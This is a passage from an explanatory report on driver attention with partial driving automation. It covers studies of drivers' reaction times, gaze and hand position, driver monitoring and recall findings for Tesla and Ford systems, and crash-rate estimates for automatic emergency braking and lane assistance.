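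However, a slow response can also mean that a driver is drowsy or bored. Biondi and colleagues also found slower responses with Autopilot on, and they worried that this was the reason. On their interpretation, the Utah drivers would have been less alert with automation at first and improved with practice. Reaction times alone cannot show which interpretation is right. The differences are also tiny. A car at 110 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in 45 milliseconds.

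Brain activity might show which interpretation is right. The researchers recorded it with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical signals at the scalp. In these signals, frontal theta power rises with mental effort, and parietal alpha power rises when people stop taking in what they see. Neither changed significantly with automation, before or after the weeks of practice.

This is some evidence against the idea that drivers disengage mentally, but the alpha signal was not very sensitive. It rose about fourfold when people closed their eyes, but it did not differ significantly between driving and sitting in a parked car pressing the button, so it could easily miss a partial loss of attention. Theta did differ between driving and parking, so its failure to change with automation is stronger evidence. The test was also unlikely to bore drivers, since a researcher was in the car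 and the buzzer went off every few seconds.

The most optimistic result comes from a simulator study, the Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022), in which Weaver, Chao and Philips put 48 people through four drives over about two weeks. A quarter had a form of ACC, a quarter had lane keeping assistance, a quarter had both, and a quarter had neither. From the second or third drive onwards, the people with ACC looked more through the windscreen and less at the inside of the car than those without it. They no longer had to keep checking their speed.

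In the first and last drives, a deer ran out or a barrel rolled across the road. Of the twelve drivers in each group, the number who crashed fell from eleven to nine with ACC, from twelve to eight with both systems, and from eleven to nine with no system. It rose from nine to eleven with lane keeping assistance alone. None of these changes was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that experience with the systems did not impair drivers' responses. But the groups were small and the emergencies were so hard that more than 80% of drivers crashed, so the test had little chance of showing that one group had become less ready than another.

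The lane keeping assistance vibrated the seat near the edge of the lane and steered back only when the car crossed the line, so nobody in the experiment had lane centering. The gaze results therefore provide little evidence about cars that steer continuously, but they are useful to compare with the Tesla recordings. In both, drivers using automation needed fewer of the glances that driving normally requires. Drivers in the simulator used the time this freed to look at the road, while drivers on real motorways spent more of their time looking at the screen.

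### Does looking away mean responding worse?

A glance away from the road does harm only if something happens during it and the driver looks back too late. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the system fails to react. Let *G* be the time gap to that car, *R* the driver's reaction time and *L* the length of the glance. The driver will be late if the braking starts within the first

*L* − (*G* − *R*)

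seconds of the glance, and if this is zero or less, the driver is never late. With a gap of 1.7 seconds and a reaction time of 1 second, a two-second glance contains 1.3 dangerous seconds, while four half-second glances contain none. This is why the rise in glances of more than two seconds matters more than the total time spent looking away. If ACC extends the gap to 2.5 seconds, the dangerous part of a two-second glance falls to half a second. A longer gap does nothing, though, if the car drifts out of its lane or approaches a stopped lorry that it has not detected.

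The formula also treats every moment as equally risky, but the main defence of these drivers is that they look away when little is likely to happen. Good evidence shows that they take some account of the situation. Morando, Victor and Dozza, in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, found that where drivers looked depended closely on whether they were following another car and how light it was, as well as on automation. In the European trial of ACC, the extra side tasks disappeared during incidents. The MIT study of Tesla owners found no late responses among the takeovers it examined. In a passage quoted by CleanTechnica, Morando and colleagues warned against equating glances with inattention. They wrote that nobody knows how much attention a driver needs with automation to be as safe as in a conventional car.

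However, Morando and colleagues found that the Tesla drivers' glances at the road hardly changed in length. Drivers who were carefully managing the risk of longer glances away might be expected to look at the road for longer in between, to catch up on what they had missed. They may still have learned more from each glance, because a driver who is not steering can watch distant traffic instead of the lane just ahead. The Federal Highway Administration cites work by Mars, Franch and Navarro in which drivers with automated steering did look further ahead in bends. But this helps only if drivers use the glance to search for hazards.

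Choosing a safe moment to look away also depends on seeing danger coming, and the system can fail without warning even on an empty road, where drivers feel safest looking down. Drivers' judgement therefore probably protects them well against ordinary traffic hazards but poorly against unexpected system failures, and the general view is mostly about those failures.

Hand position can also affect how quickly drivers take over. In Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023), drivers took over 2.4 seconds after the automation switched itself off if their hands were off the wheel, and 1.8 seconds after if one hand was on it. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 18 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. The delay is a disadvantage of driving with hands off the wheel, though usually a harmless one.

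Evidence linking inattention to danger is thin and contradictory. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety comparison, side tasks had no significant effect on the rate of safety-critical events in either group. After adjustment for exposure, the new users had a higher rate of these events with the systems on, even though they had not become more distracted. They may have been testing what the systems could do. That group had only 54 events, 24 of them with the systems on.

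*Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and their Safety Consequences* covers a year of recordings from 50 owners, in which 47 of 235 safety-critical events involved automation. Drivers were misusing the automation in 57% of those 47 events, for example by doing a side task or taking their hands off the wheel. That percentage alone doesn't show whether events were more likely during misuse, because we would also need to know how often drivers misused the systems when nothing went wrong. If they did so for 57% of their automated driving, the rate of events was the same with or without misuse, but if they did so for 20%, the rate was about five times as high during misuse. Reagan's remark that investigators found disengagement to be a major factor in every fatal partial-automation crash that IIHS had seen investigated has the same limitation, because investigators do not examine the trips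 on which a disengaged driver arrived safely.

Searching the forward video, which would fill the gap in the MIT study, could also settle much of this. Researchers would note whether the driver was looking at the road when each hazard or system mistake began, and do the same for random moments on similar stretches of road. If drivers were looking away at 30% of the random moments but only 10% of the hazards, they would be choosing well when to look away, whereas equal percentages would mean they were not. The researchers would need to count system mistakes separately from traffic hazards, measure how long each driver took to respond, and repeat the analysis for the same people on days when they had to drive manually.

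## Can design keep drivers attentive?

Cars that do the same share of the driving can differ in how they monitor drivers and respond to their steering. Some check the driver's eyes, while others check only whether the steering wheel moves. When the driver steers a little, lane centering stays on in some cars and switches off in others. These differences should matter little if the general view is right. But if the problem lies in particular designs, drivers of better systems should be more ready to act and eventually crash less.

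### How cars check on their drivers

Partial automation relies on the driver as a backup, and driver monitoring systems check whether the driver is paying attention. They infer attention from behaviour because they cannot measure it directly. Many cars have a torque sensor, which registers small turning forces on the steering wheel. Others have a wheel that detects touch, or a camera that tracks the driver's head or eyes.

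If the car detects no sign of attention, it issues reminders that become more insistent. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the sequence in a 2020 Tesla Model 3, which relied on a torque sensor. A small grey icon and a flashing blue light on the central screen ask the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver doesn't respond, the icon turns red and the car chimes once, then twice. Finally, the car sounds a continuous tone, slows down and disables lane centering for the rest of the drive (a lockout). Starting gently avoids annoying drivers or startling them into swerving. The slowdown makes any crash less severe if the driver is asleep or ill, and the lockout penalises a driver who is ignoring the alerts.

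The torque sensor made mistakes in both directions. Drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel before 52% of the mildest alerts, because a resting hand may not turn the wheel enough to register. They could also stop an alert by rolling a button on the wheel, which they did 14% of the time, or by nudging the wheel with a knee, and neither requires looking at the road.

An alert meant to restore attention can also distract drivers. Drivers looked at the road or mirrors for 77% of the ten seconds before a mild alert, but only 56% of the time during it, because they had to look at the screen to read it.

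### A month of reminders

Mueller and colleagues lent the Teslas to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Over a month, the drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. The table shows the researchers' estimates for the first and last weeks.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
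| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage alert | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Average time to put a hand on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |

Drivers ended first-stage alerts about 0.4 seconds sooner, but those with both hands off the wheel took just as long as before to put one back. The researchers' conclusion that people learned to respond faster is therefore only partly true. Drivers may have learned which small movement would stop the alert, without becoming any readier to drive. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner once the alert had stopped.

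Meanwhile, drivers did more of what the reminders were meant to prevent. In the periods around first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the last. Side tasks and glances away from the road each rose by 9 points. Drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the alerts escalated.

Multiplying the number of alerts by their average length gives about 970 seconds of alerts per 1,000 miles in the first week and 1,040 in the last. The total barely changed, but drivers had more short lapses and fewer long ones. That is an improvement if most crashes happen during long lapses, but it might not be if they happen during glances of two or three seconds.

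Four drivers had 16 lockouts between them, nine in the first week and one in the last. Three of the four tried to switch the system back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds of a lockout. The decline in lockouts suggests that they deter misuse, but the evidence is weak because one driver had 12 of the 16.

The study also had no comparison group without reminders, so it cannot show how these drivers would have behaved without them. Drivers in the Utah study handled their phones more as the weeks passed, even when driving manually. The Tesla results do show that drivers respond closely to a system's rules. They adapted much more to the wheel movement that the sensor measured than to the attention that the designers wanted.

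### What a gaze camera can miss

Cameras measure something closer to attention, but drivers can pass their checks without watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined two crashes from early 2024 in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In both, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph at night. Neither driver braked, and neither Mach-E braked automatically.

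In San Antonio, Texas, the camera recorded where the driver looked in the last five seconds:

| Direction | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The car issued an alert only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and each brief glance at the road reset the timer. It alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but the system still classed him as attentive at the end.

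The same camera could have been used to limit the total time a driver looks away. This driver would have exceeded a limit of, say, ten seconds in any thirty. Shortening the timer would not have been enough, because each of his last three glances at the screen lasted less than two seconds. A five-second timer also allows long single glances. With the 1.7-second gap and one-second reaction time used earlier, a driver who looks away for five seconds would respond too late to braking that began during the first 4.3 seconds.

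In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash. An image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding a rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators put another person in the same model of car with a phone in that position. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system recorded him as looking at the road. The camera, mounted behind the wheel and pointing at his face, could detect the direction of his gaze but not the phone in his line of sight.

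Better monitoring might not have prevented the Philadelphia crash, since the driver was also impaired and driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. But both cases show that a car can have a gaze camera and still do little about some common kinds of distraction.

### Sharing the steering

Another approach is to keep the driver physically involved. With shared steering, the driver can move the car within its lane while lane centering stays on. Researchers call a system "haptic shared control" when the driver and the machine both apply force to the wheel and the driver can feel what the machine is doing.

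*Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (IIHS, 2024) describes Alexandra Mueller's survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems stayed on when the driver steered gently. Tesla's switched off and the driver had to reactivate it, while General Motors' stopped steering until the driver had returned the car to the middle of the lane and let go. Mueller showed the owners videos of motorway driving and asked what they would do. The table compares Ford and Nissan owners with Tesla and General Motors owners.

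| Situation in the video | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would keep both hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely | Similar |
| Passing a pickup and trailer touching the lane line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Passing a pickup and trailer that had been weaving | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

Each group included one system that allowed hands-free driving and one that required hands on the wheel, so that difference alone should not explain the results. Mueller suggested that drivers are reluctant to intervene if they then have to keep switching the system back on. Most owners believed their system allowed shared steering, whether or not it did. If the design influenced their answers, it probably did so through habit rather than a correct understanding of the system.

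The survey has two serious weaknesses. People who say they would put their hands on the wheel may not do so, and people who buy a Nissan may differ from people who buy a Tesla in ways that affect how they drive. The percentages are also relative, so "48% less likely to keep both hands off" could mean 26% of drivers instead of 50%, or about 2% instead of 4%.

The earlier IIHS survey of about 600 owners shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of one feature. Only 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which has shared steering, were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 53% for Super Cruise. Super Cruise owners were the most comfortable even though theirs was the system with a long-established gaze camera and a lockout. But its advertisements also showed drivers clapping along to music, and most of its owners were men over 50. Being allowed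 to let go of the wheel may shape drivers' expectations more than the warnings do.

Steering that switches off can also cause crashes directly. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the regulator's investigation of Autopilot, describes 111 crashes in which drivers appeared to have cancelled the automatic steering by accident while cruise control stayed on. They may have nudged the wheel without realising that the car had stopped steering. Investigators examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested resumed steering without the driver doing anything further. This is stronger evidence that the design matters than the survey provides, although NHTSA did not measure how often drivers of the other systems had similar crashes.

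### What drivers are told to expect

A firmer test changes one thing about a single car. *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) reports such a test, done at Virginia Tech with a modified Infiniti. The researchers set its automatic steering to be more or less capable and separately trained drivers to expect a more or less capable system, so some of the 96 drivers received an accurate description and others a misleading one. The drivers used the car on public roads, then on a test track, where the researchers asked them to text or watch videos during some stretches.

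On public roads, drivers with high expectations were more likely to have their hands off the wheel most of the time (odds ratio 3.1, 95% interval 1.0 to 9.3). If 20% of drivers with low expectations drove this way, an odds ratio of 3.1 would mean that 44% of those with high expectations did. The interval only just excludes no effect, so the true difference could be small. The steering's actual capability had no detectable effect on whether drivers kept their hands off the wheel, so what they had heard about the car seemed to matter more, at least at first, than what it could do.

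Halfway through the track session, the car either steered out of its lane or came upon a slow vehicle that the car ahead had blocked from view. Neither expectations nor capability had a detectable effect on how quickly drivers responded. In 13 cases the driver had not responded after six seconds, and the experimenter stepped in. Some drivers who saw the slow vehicle chose not to brake because they wanted to "see what the car would do".

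Those 13 cases contrast sharply with the MIT study, which found no late responses but could miss drivers who never noticed a hazard. The 13 cases also occurred in a setting that encouraged passivity, since many drivers were doing a side task at the researchers' request and a safety driver sat behind them with a second steering wheel.

After the surprise, drivers kept their hands on the wheel more and spent 3.2 percentage points less time looking away from the road, but their stated trust in the steering did not fall. This is another reason to be careful with surveys, which can miss changes in behavior.

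### Autopilot and its recall

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot is the most detailed case of safeguards that did not match what a system could do. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside about half because data were missing, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 included 145 that involved loss of grip, for example on a wet road, and 111 that involved accidental steering overrides. In the other 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

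Investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten in 19. In 82% of 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. The drivers had nevertheless met Tesla's requirements for showing they were engaged. NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with few limits on how drivers could use the system.

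These crashes don't contradict MIT's finding that drivers were never late, because MIT recorded too few miles to include many events this rare. NHTSA's investigation shows that inattentive drivers crashed while satisfying the monitor. Because it started from crashes, it doesn't show how often this happened per mile or whether a stricter monitor would have prevented most of the crashes.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to change their software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the changes:

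- Tesla enlarged the alerts and, in two models, moved them higher on the screen.
- The car monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and when they approached traffic lights and similar controls off the motorway.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week.
- A new single-pull setting switched off both steering and cruise control if the driver overrode the steering.

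The last change addressed the accidental overrides, but it was optional and off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers could also turn it off while driving.

By January 2026, about 99% of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is less clear whether the update worked. After 20 further crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the update in April 2024 (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). In tests with the cabin camera covered, its engineers could find no difference in when the warnings began.

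Twenty crashes in about four and a half months is between four and five a month, compared with about 18 a month in the year to August 2023, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes in the same three categories. This apparent fall of three quarters can't be credited to the recall, because the count of 20 was preliminary, it covered only cars that had already received the update, and drivers may have used Autopilot for fewer miles over those months.

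Some drivers still defeat the safeguards. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News counted 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested the monitoring with sunglasses, hats and covered cameras. The videos cannot show how common this is or whether a person is pretending, but they suggest that the recall did not stop the most extreme misuse. NHTSA also has two open investigations into Full Self-Driving (Supervised), one into traffic violations and one into its performance in poor visibility.

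### Ratings and rules

Other companies besides Tesla also had weak safeguards. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems from nine makers. IIHS rated eleven poor, two marginal and one, Teammate in the Lexus LS, acceptable. The table shows how many systems met every requirement in four of the areas tested.

| Area | Main requirements | Systems that met them all |
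|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detect a covered camera, a hidden face, a driver looking down, and hands that are off the wheel or busy | 0 |
| Reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or a slowdown within 20 | 4 |
| Emergency response | Slow down within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out | 1 |
| Safety features | Work only with seat belts, automatic emergency braking (AEB) and lane departure prevention on | 3 |

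IIHS also wanted drivers to start or confirm every lane change and to be able to steer without switching off lane centering. More systems did well on these criteria. In every area, at least one system performed well, so the technology for better safeguards already existed, and some makers might need only a software update. Several makers were already making changes, and the two Tesla versions predated the recall, so the ratings describe the systems of early 2024.

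Both Ford systems met all the requirements for reminders and nearly met those for monitoring, yet BlueCruise did not stop the San Antonio driver from looking repeatedly at his screen. The IIHS test used a driver who looked away continuously. A system can respond well to that driver and still miss one who glances up every second or two. A good rating for reminders therefore shows only that a system responds to the behaviour tested.

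The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which gives cars safety ratings, has addressed this gap. According to NTSB, a car needs eye or head tracking to earn Euro NCAP's top ratings, and the system must detect distraction that accumulates over repeated glances away from the road. These conditions are not legal requirements. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, sets approval rules for newer Level 2 systems in Europe and other places that apply UN vehicle rules. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to escalate its warnings if not. The United States has no equivalent performance standard for driver monitoring, and NTSB has called for one.

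### Changed behaviour or fewer crashes?

The evidence that design changes behaviour is fairly good. Drivers adjusted to Tesla's reminders within weeks, and what people heard about the Infiniti affected where they put their hands. These findings are hard to reconcile with the strict view that design makes little difference. But none of these studies shows that better safeguards reduce crashes, and the one that measured responses to an emergency found no effect of expectations.

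Attention and safety may not improve together. A car that slows down when its driver stops responding may prevent deaths without making anyone more attentive. A reminder that breaks long lapses into short ones may improve measured attention but still leave drivers at risk of hitting a car stopped in their lane.

The recall offers an unusual chance to find out, because it changed the safeguards in about two million cars without changing the level of automation. NHTSA asked Tesla for the number of warnings and the miles driven each week with Autopilot on, with and without the update. Combined with a complete count of crashes, those figures would let researchers compare crash rates before and after the update. They would have to account for changes in roads, weather and other software, but they would be measuring crashes rather than what drivers do with their hands and eyes.

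## Crash records for automation that steps in only in emergencies

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) and lane keeping assistance are now common enough that researchers can count crashes instead of measuring where drivers look. Most of these counts come from police reports, which do not show how far each car had travelled, so researchers usually estimate exposure from the crashes themselves, a method called quasi-induced exposure.

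### Using crashes to estimate exposure

The method compares crashes that a feature should prevent with crashes that it should not affect. AEB should prevent a car from running into the vehicle ahead (a striking crash). It should have little effect on how often other drivers hit the car from behind (a struck crash), since that depends mostly on them. If one group of cars covers twice the distance of another, other drivers should hit its cars from behind about twice as often, so researchers can use the number of struck crashes to compare how far the groups drove.

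The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data, tested this assumption. Its *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) matched odometer readings from 8.6 million small SUVs and pickups, made by nine companies, to police reports from 16 states.

| | With AEB | Without AEB |
|---|---|---|
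| Striking crashes | 6,104 | 5,213 |
| Struck crashes | 25,925 | 10,502 |
| Miles driven | 66.8 billion | 23.7 billion |

The vehicles with AEB had more striking crashes in total, but they also covered nearly three times the distance. To allow for this without using the mileage, divide striking crashes by struck crashes in each group:

- with AEB: 6,104 ÷ 25,925 = 0.235
- without AEB: 5,213 ÷ 10,502 = 0.496

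Dividing 0.235 by 0.496 gives 0.47, so vehicles with AEB had 53% fewer striking crashes for the same number of struck crashes. Vehicles with AEB also tend to be newer, which could itself lower their crash rate. After adjusting for model year, calendar year, state and whether the vehicle belonged to a fleet, PARTS put the reduction at 48%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 51%.

Odometer readings gave nearly the same result, so struck crashes were a good substitute for miles in these vehicles. Vehicles with AEB had 9.1 striking crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 22.0 for those without it. Their rate was 58% lower before adjustment and 50% lower after it (interval 47% to 53%).

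Struck crashes are not always a good control. If a feature multiplies the rate of striking crashes by *a* and the rate of struck crashes by *b*, the method gives *a* ÷ *b* instead of *a*. Antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, show how large the error can be. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Leonard Evans, a General Motors researcher, used side impacts to estimate exposure. He found that on wet roads antilock brakes cut striking crashes by 32% but raised struck crashes by 30%, presumably because a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less room. Using struck crashes as the control would have given 0.68 ÷ 1.30, or 0.52, making the 32% reduction look like 48%.

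AEB could have the same effect, especially if it often brakes for no reason. But in the mileage data, vehicles with AEB had 6% fewer struck crashes per mile, with an interval from 1% to 10%. A more cautious calculation that treated each vehicle separately gave a wider interval, from a 3% rise to a 14% fall. If the true figure is 6%, quasi-induced exposure slightly understates the benefit of AEB, and the 48% should be about 51%. The result also suggests that needless braking does not cause enough collisions from behind to raise the total.

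A harder problem is that struck crashes measure how far people drive, not how carefully. Careful drivers rarely hit the car ahead, but other people can still hit them. In PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), drivers aged 14 to 24 had about 1.4 striking crashes for every struck crash, while drivers aged 35 to 54 had about 0.5. Older drivers were also more likely to have AEB, so without an adjustment for age, some of the effect of their caution would look like an effect of AEB. The main PARTS studies adjust for the driver's age and gender, alcohol and drugs, recorded distraction, weather, lighting and speed limit, among other things, but they cannot adjust for caution that police reports don't record.

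### How many crashes the features prevent

The largest study of these features is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). It combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports from 16 states. About 7.7 million of the vehicles had been in a crash, including 2.1 million in the kinds of crash used in the study. The table shows the estimated reductions, with 95% intervals in brackets and increases as negative numbers.

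| Feature | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian AEB | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
| Lane departure warning only | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping assistance | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
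| Warning, lane keeping assistance and lane centering | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

Each row counts only the crashes that the feature is meant to prevent. For AEB, these are crashes into the vehicle ahead. For pedestrian AEB, they are frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists, or people on scooters or in wheelchairs, and "all crashes" means those with at least a possible injury. For the lane features, they are crashes in which a single vehicle leaves the road.

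Automatic emergency braking (AEB) roughly halves rear-end crashes. The confidence interval is narrow, so any serious error in this estimate would have to come from bias rather than chance. The reduction grew from 45.5% in model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% in 2021 to 2023. Few recent cars lack AEB, and newer cars crash less for other reasons too, so PARTS subtracted an estimate of those other effects from the benefit it credited to AEB.

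To measure the effect on injuries, the researchers compared serious striking crashes with struck crashes of every severity, because using only serious struck crashes would have distorted the measure of exposure. AEB may prevent a crash or slow the car enough to make a serious crash minor, and the estimates combine both benefits.

AEB reduced fatal and serious rear-end crashes by 42%, less than the 57% reduction in minor injury crashes. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes more often involve high speeds and impaired drivers, which AEB is not designed to handle. The two fatal Mustang Mach-E crashes, both at more than 70 mph, fit this pattern. There were too few fatal crashes to analyse separately, so the 42% figure should not be applied to deaths alone.

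Lane keeping assistance has a much smaller effect, partly because many drivers turn it off. If it was on in half of the cases where a car would otherwise have run off the road, a 5.3% fall in crashes across all equipped cars would mean a fall of about 11% while it was on. Struck crashes are also a poorer measure of exposure here, because cars tend to leave the road on fast rural roads, while rear-end crashes happen more in traffic.

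The warning alone had no significant effect, which fits the earlier point that a machine that only warns is a weak backup. But the intervals for the warning alone and for the warning with lane keeping assistance overlap, so the evidence that steering adds much is only suggestive. Adding lane centering also made no clear difference, but PARTS did not know how much drivers used it.

### Where AEB helps less

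The 2026 PARTS study looked for conditions in which cars with AEB made up an unusually large share of striking crashes, and found them among older drivers, on curves, and on snow and ice. The study's counts show that these larger shares don't mean AEB is dangerous in those conditions. The last column below gives the results of the calculation used for the mileage data, without adjustment.

| Condition | AEB share of striking crashes | AEB share of struck crashes | Crude reduction |
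|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 20.6% | 38.2% | 58% |
| Wet road | 21.0% | 36.5% | 54% |
| Snow or slush | 27.7% | 33.8% | 25% |
| Ice or frost | 30.5% | 36.0% | 22% |
| Straight road | 20.5% | 37.9% | 58% |
| Curve | 25.4% | 37.3% | 43% |
| Driver aged 14 to 24 | 17.8% | 34.3% | 59% |
| Driver aged 75 or over | 31.5% | 44.5% | 43% |

On icy roads, cars with AEB make up a smaller share of striking crashes than of struck crashes, though their share of striking crashes is larger than on dry roads. A feature that works in all conditions, but better in some than in others, would produce this pattern. The only condition in the study where cars with AEB made up a larger share of striking crashes than of struck crashes was strong wind or blowing sand, soil or snow, and that category contained just 348 striking crashes.

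The crude percentages are probably too high. PARTS notes that its earlier study, which adjusted for other differences, found reductions of 52.3% for drivers under 25 and 35.3% for those aged 75 or over. The result for ice and snow may also partly reflect geography, because both the weather and the proportion of cars with AEB vary by region.

Some of the differences have plausible physical explanations. Tyres grip less on ice, so a car takes longer to stop, and snow can obstruct sensors. On a bend, a sensor that points straight ahead may not be aimed at the vehicle in front. Weight was also a factor in PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (2025), which found that, among vehicles with AEB, every 1,000 pounds less weight was associated with about 4% fewer rear-end crashes.

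Other findings are harder to explain. Cars with pedestrian AEB were involved in 29.3% of crashes with people aged 15 to 19 who were on foot, cycling or using something like a scooter, compared with 24.0% for ages 20 to 64. Teenagers may appear in front of the car more suddenly, but PARTS could not establish this. Cars with lane assistance were overrepresented in crashes on three-lane roads and roads with five or more lanes, though many of these are the major roads the features are designed for.

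Automatic emergency braking (AEB) may work least well for older drivers, who may also miss the most hazards. If so, its overall success rate overstates how much it helps them, as with night driving.

### General Motors cars and insurance claims

In May 2026, UMTRI reported a separate study of General Motors vehicles, with similar results for rear-end crashes but a much better result for pedestrian crashes. UMTRI matched about 12 million vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 to more than 700,000 police-reported crashes in 18 states, and also used quasi-induced exposure.

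| Injury crashes | General Motors vehicles | Nine carmakers (PARTS) |
|---|---|---|
| Striking the vehicle ahead, with AEB | 57% fewer | 55.3% fewer |
| Hitting a pedestrian, with pedestrian AEB | 35% fewer | 8.5% fewer |
| Leaving the road, with lane keeping assistance | 14% fewer | 9.2% fewer |

Both studies counted pedestrian crashes with at least a possible injury, so the definition of injury does not explain the gap. PARTS also counted people on scooters and in wheelchairs, but they are unlikely to account for much of it. The General Motors vehicles were newer on average, and the PARTS figure combines good and bad systems from several companies. If the 35% is right, pedestrian AEB can be far more effective than the industry average suggests. But it is too early to rely on that figure for other makes, because AAA found that night-time performance varied widely between models.

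Insurance claims help show whether drivers have fewer crashes overall. Police reports omit many minor collisions, and a study limited to rear-end crashes would not detect an increase in other kinds. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which belongs to the same insurer-funded group as IIHS, studied Mazdas in *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025). It measured exposure in years of insurance cover and adjusted for the driver's age, gender and marital status, among other factors.

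According to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), cars with the simplest set of features, automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning, had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 9% fewer for injuries to other people. Claims for damage to the insured car fell by only 2.6%.

These reductions are smaller than 49% because the claims cover all kinds of crashes, including many that AEB cannot prevent. If a quarter of property damage claims came from hitting the vehicle ahead, and AEB halved those, the total would fall by about 12.5%. HLDI could not check this because its data do not show what kind of crash led to each claim.

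Mazda's largest set of features cut property damage claims by 39%. It included pedestrian AEB, adaptive cruise control (ACC), lane keeping assistance and automatic braking in reverse. Mazda introduced newer versions of AEB along with the extra features, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. IIHS attributes much of the gain to automatic braking in reverse, which prevents minor collisions in car parks and so saves money but probably few lives.

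The crashes that still happen cost more to repair on average, because sensors are expensive to replace and AEB mostly eliminates cheap, low-speed crashes. Insurers still paid less overall for property damage with every set of features, a point Matt Moore of IIHS-HLDI also made in a commentary described in CollisionWeek's *IIHS-HLDI’s Moore Says Crash Avoidance Systems Lower Overall Losses* (2026).

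### The carmakers' role

Carmakers are closely involved in nearly all this research. Nine supplied the equipment records for PARTS, and their employees help lead its working groups. MITRE, the non-profit that runs PARTS, did the analysis "at the direction of and in collaboration with" the partners. General Motors (GM) supplied the equipment records for UMTRI's study. *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2013-2020* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report in the same series, had five authors, three of whom worked for GM. GM (2026) presented the latest results as confirmation that its features work, alongside a list of the cheaper models that include them.

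The research would be difficult without the carmakers' help, because a vehicle identification number often does not show which optional features a car has. Even HLDI depended on Mazda for this information. The crash reports, however, come from the police. If a company wrongly listed some cars as having AEB, its system would probably look less effective, because the groups with and without AEB would become more alike.

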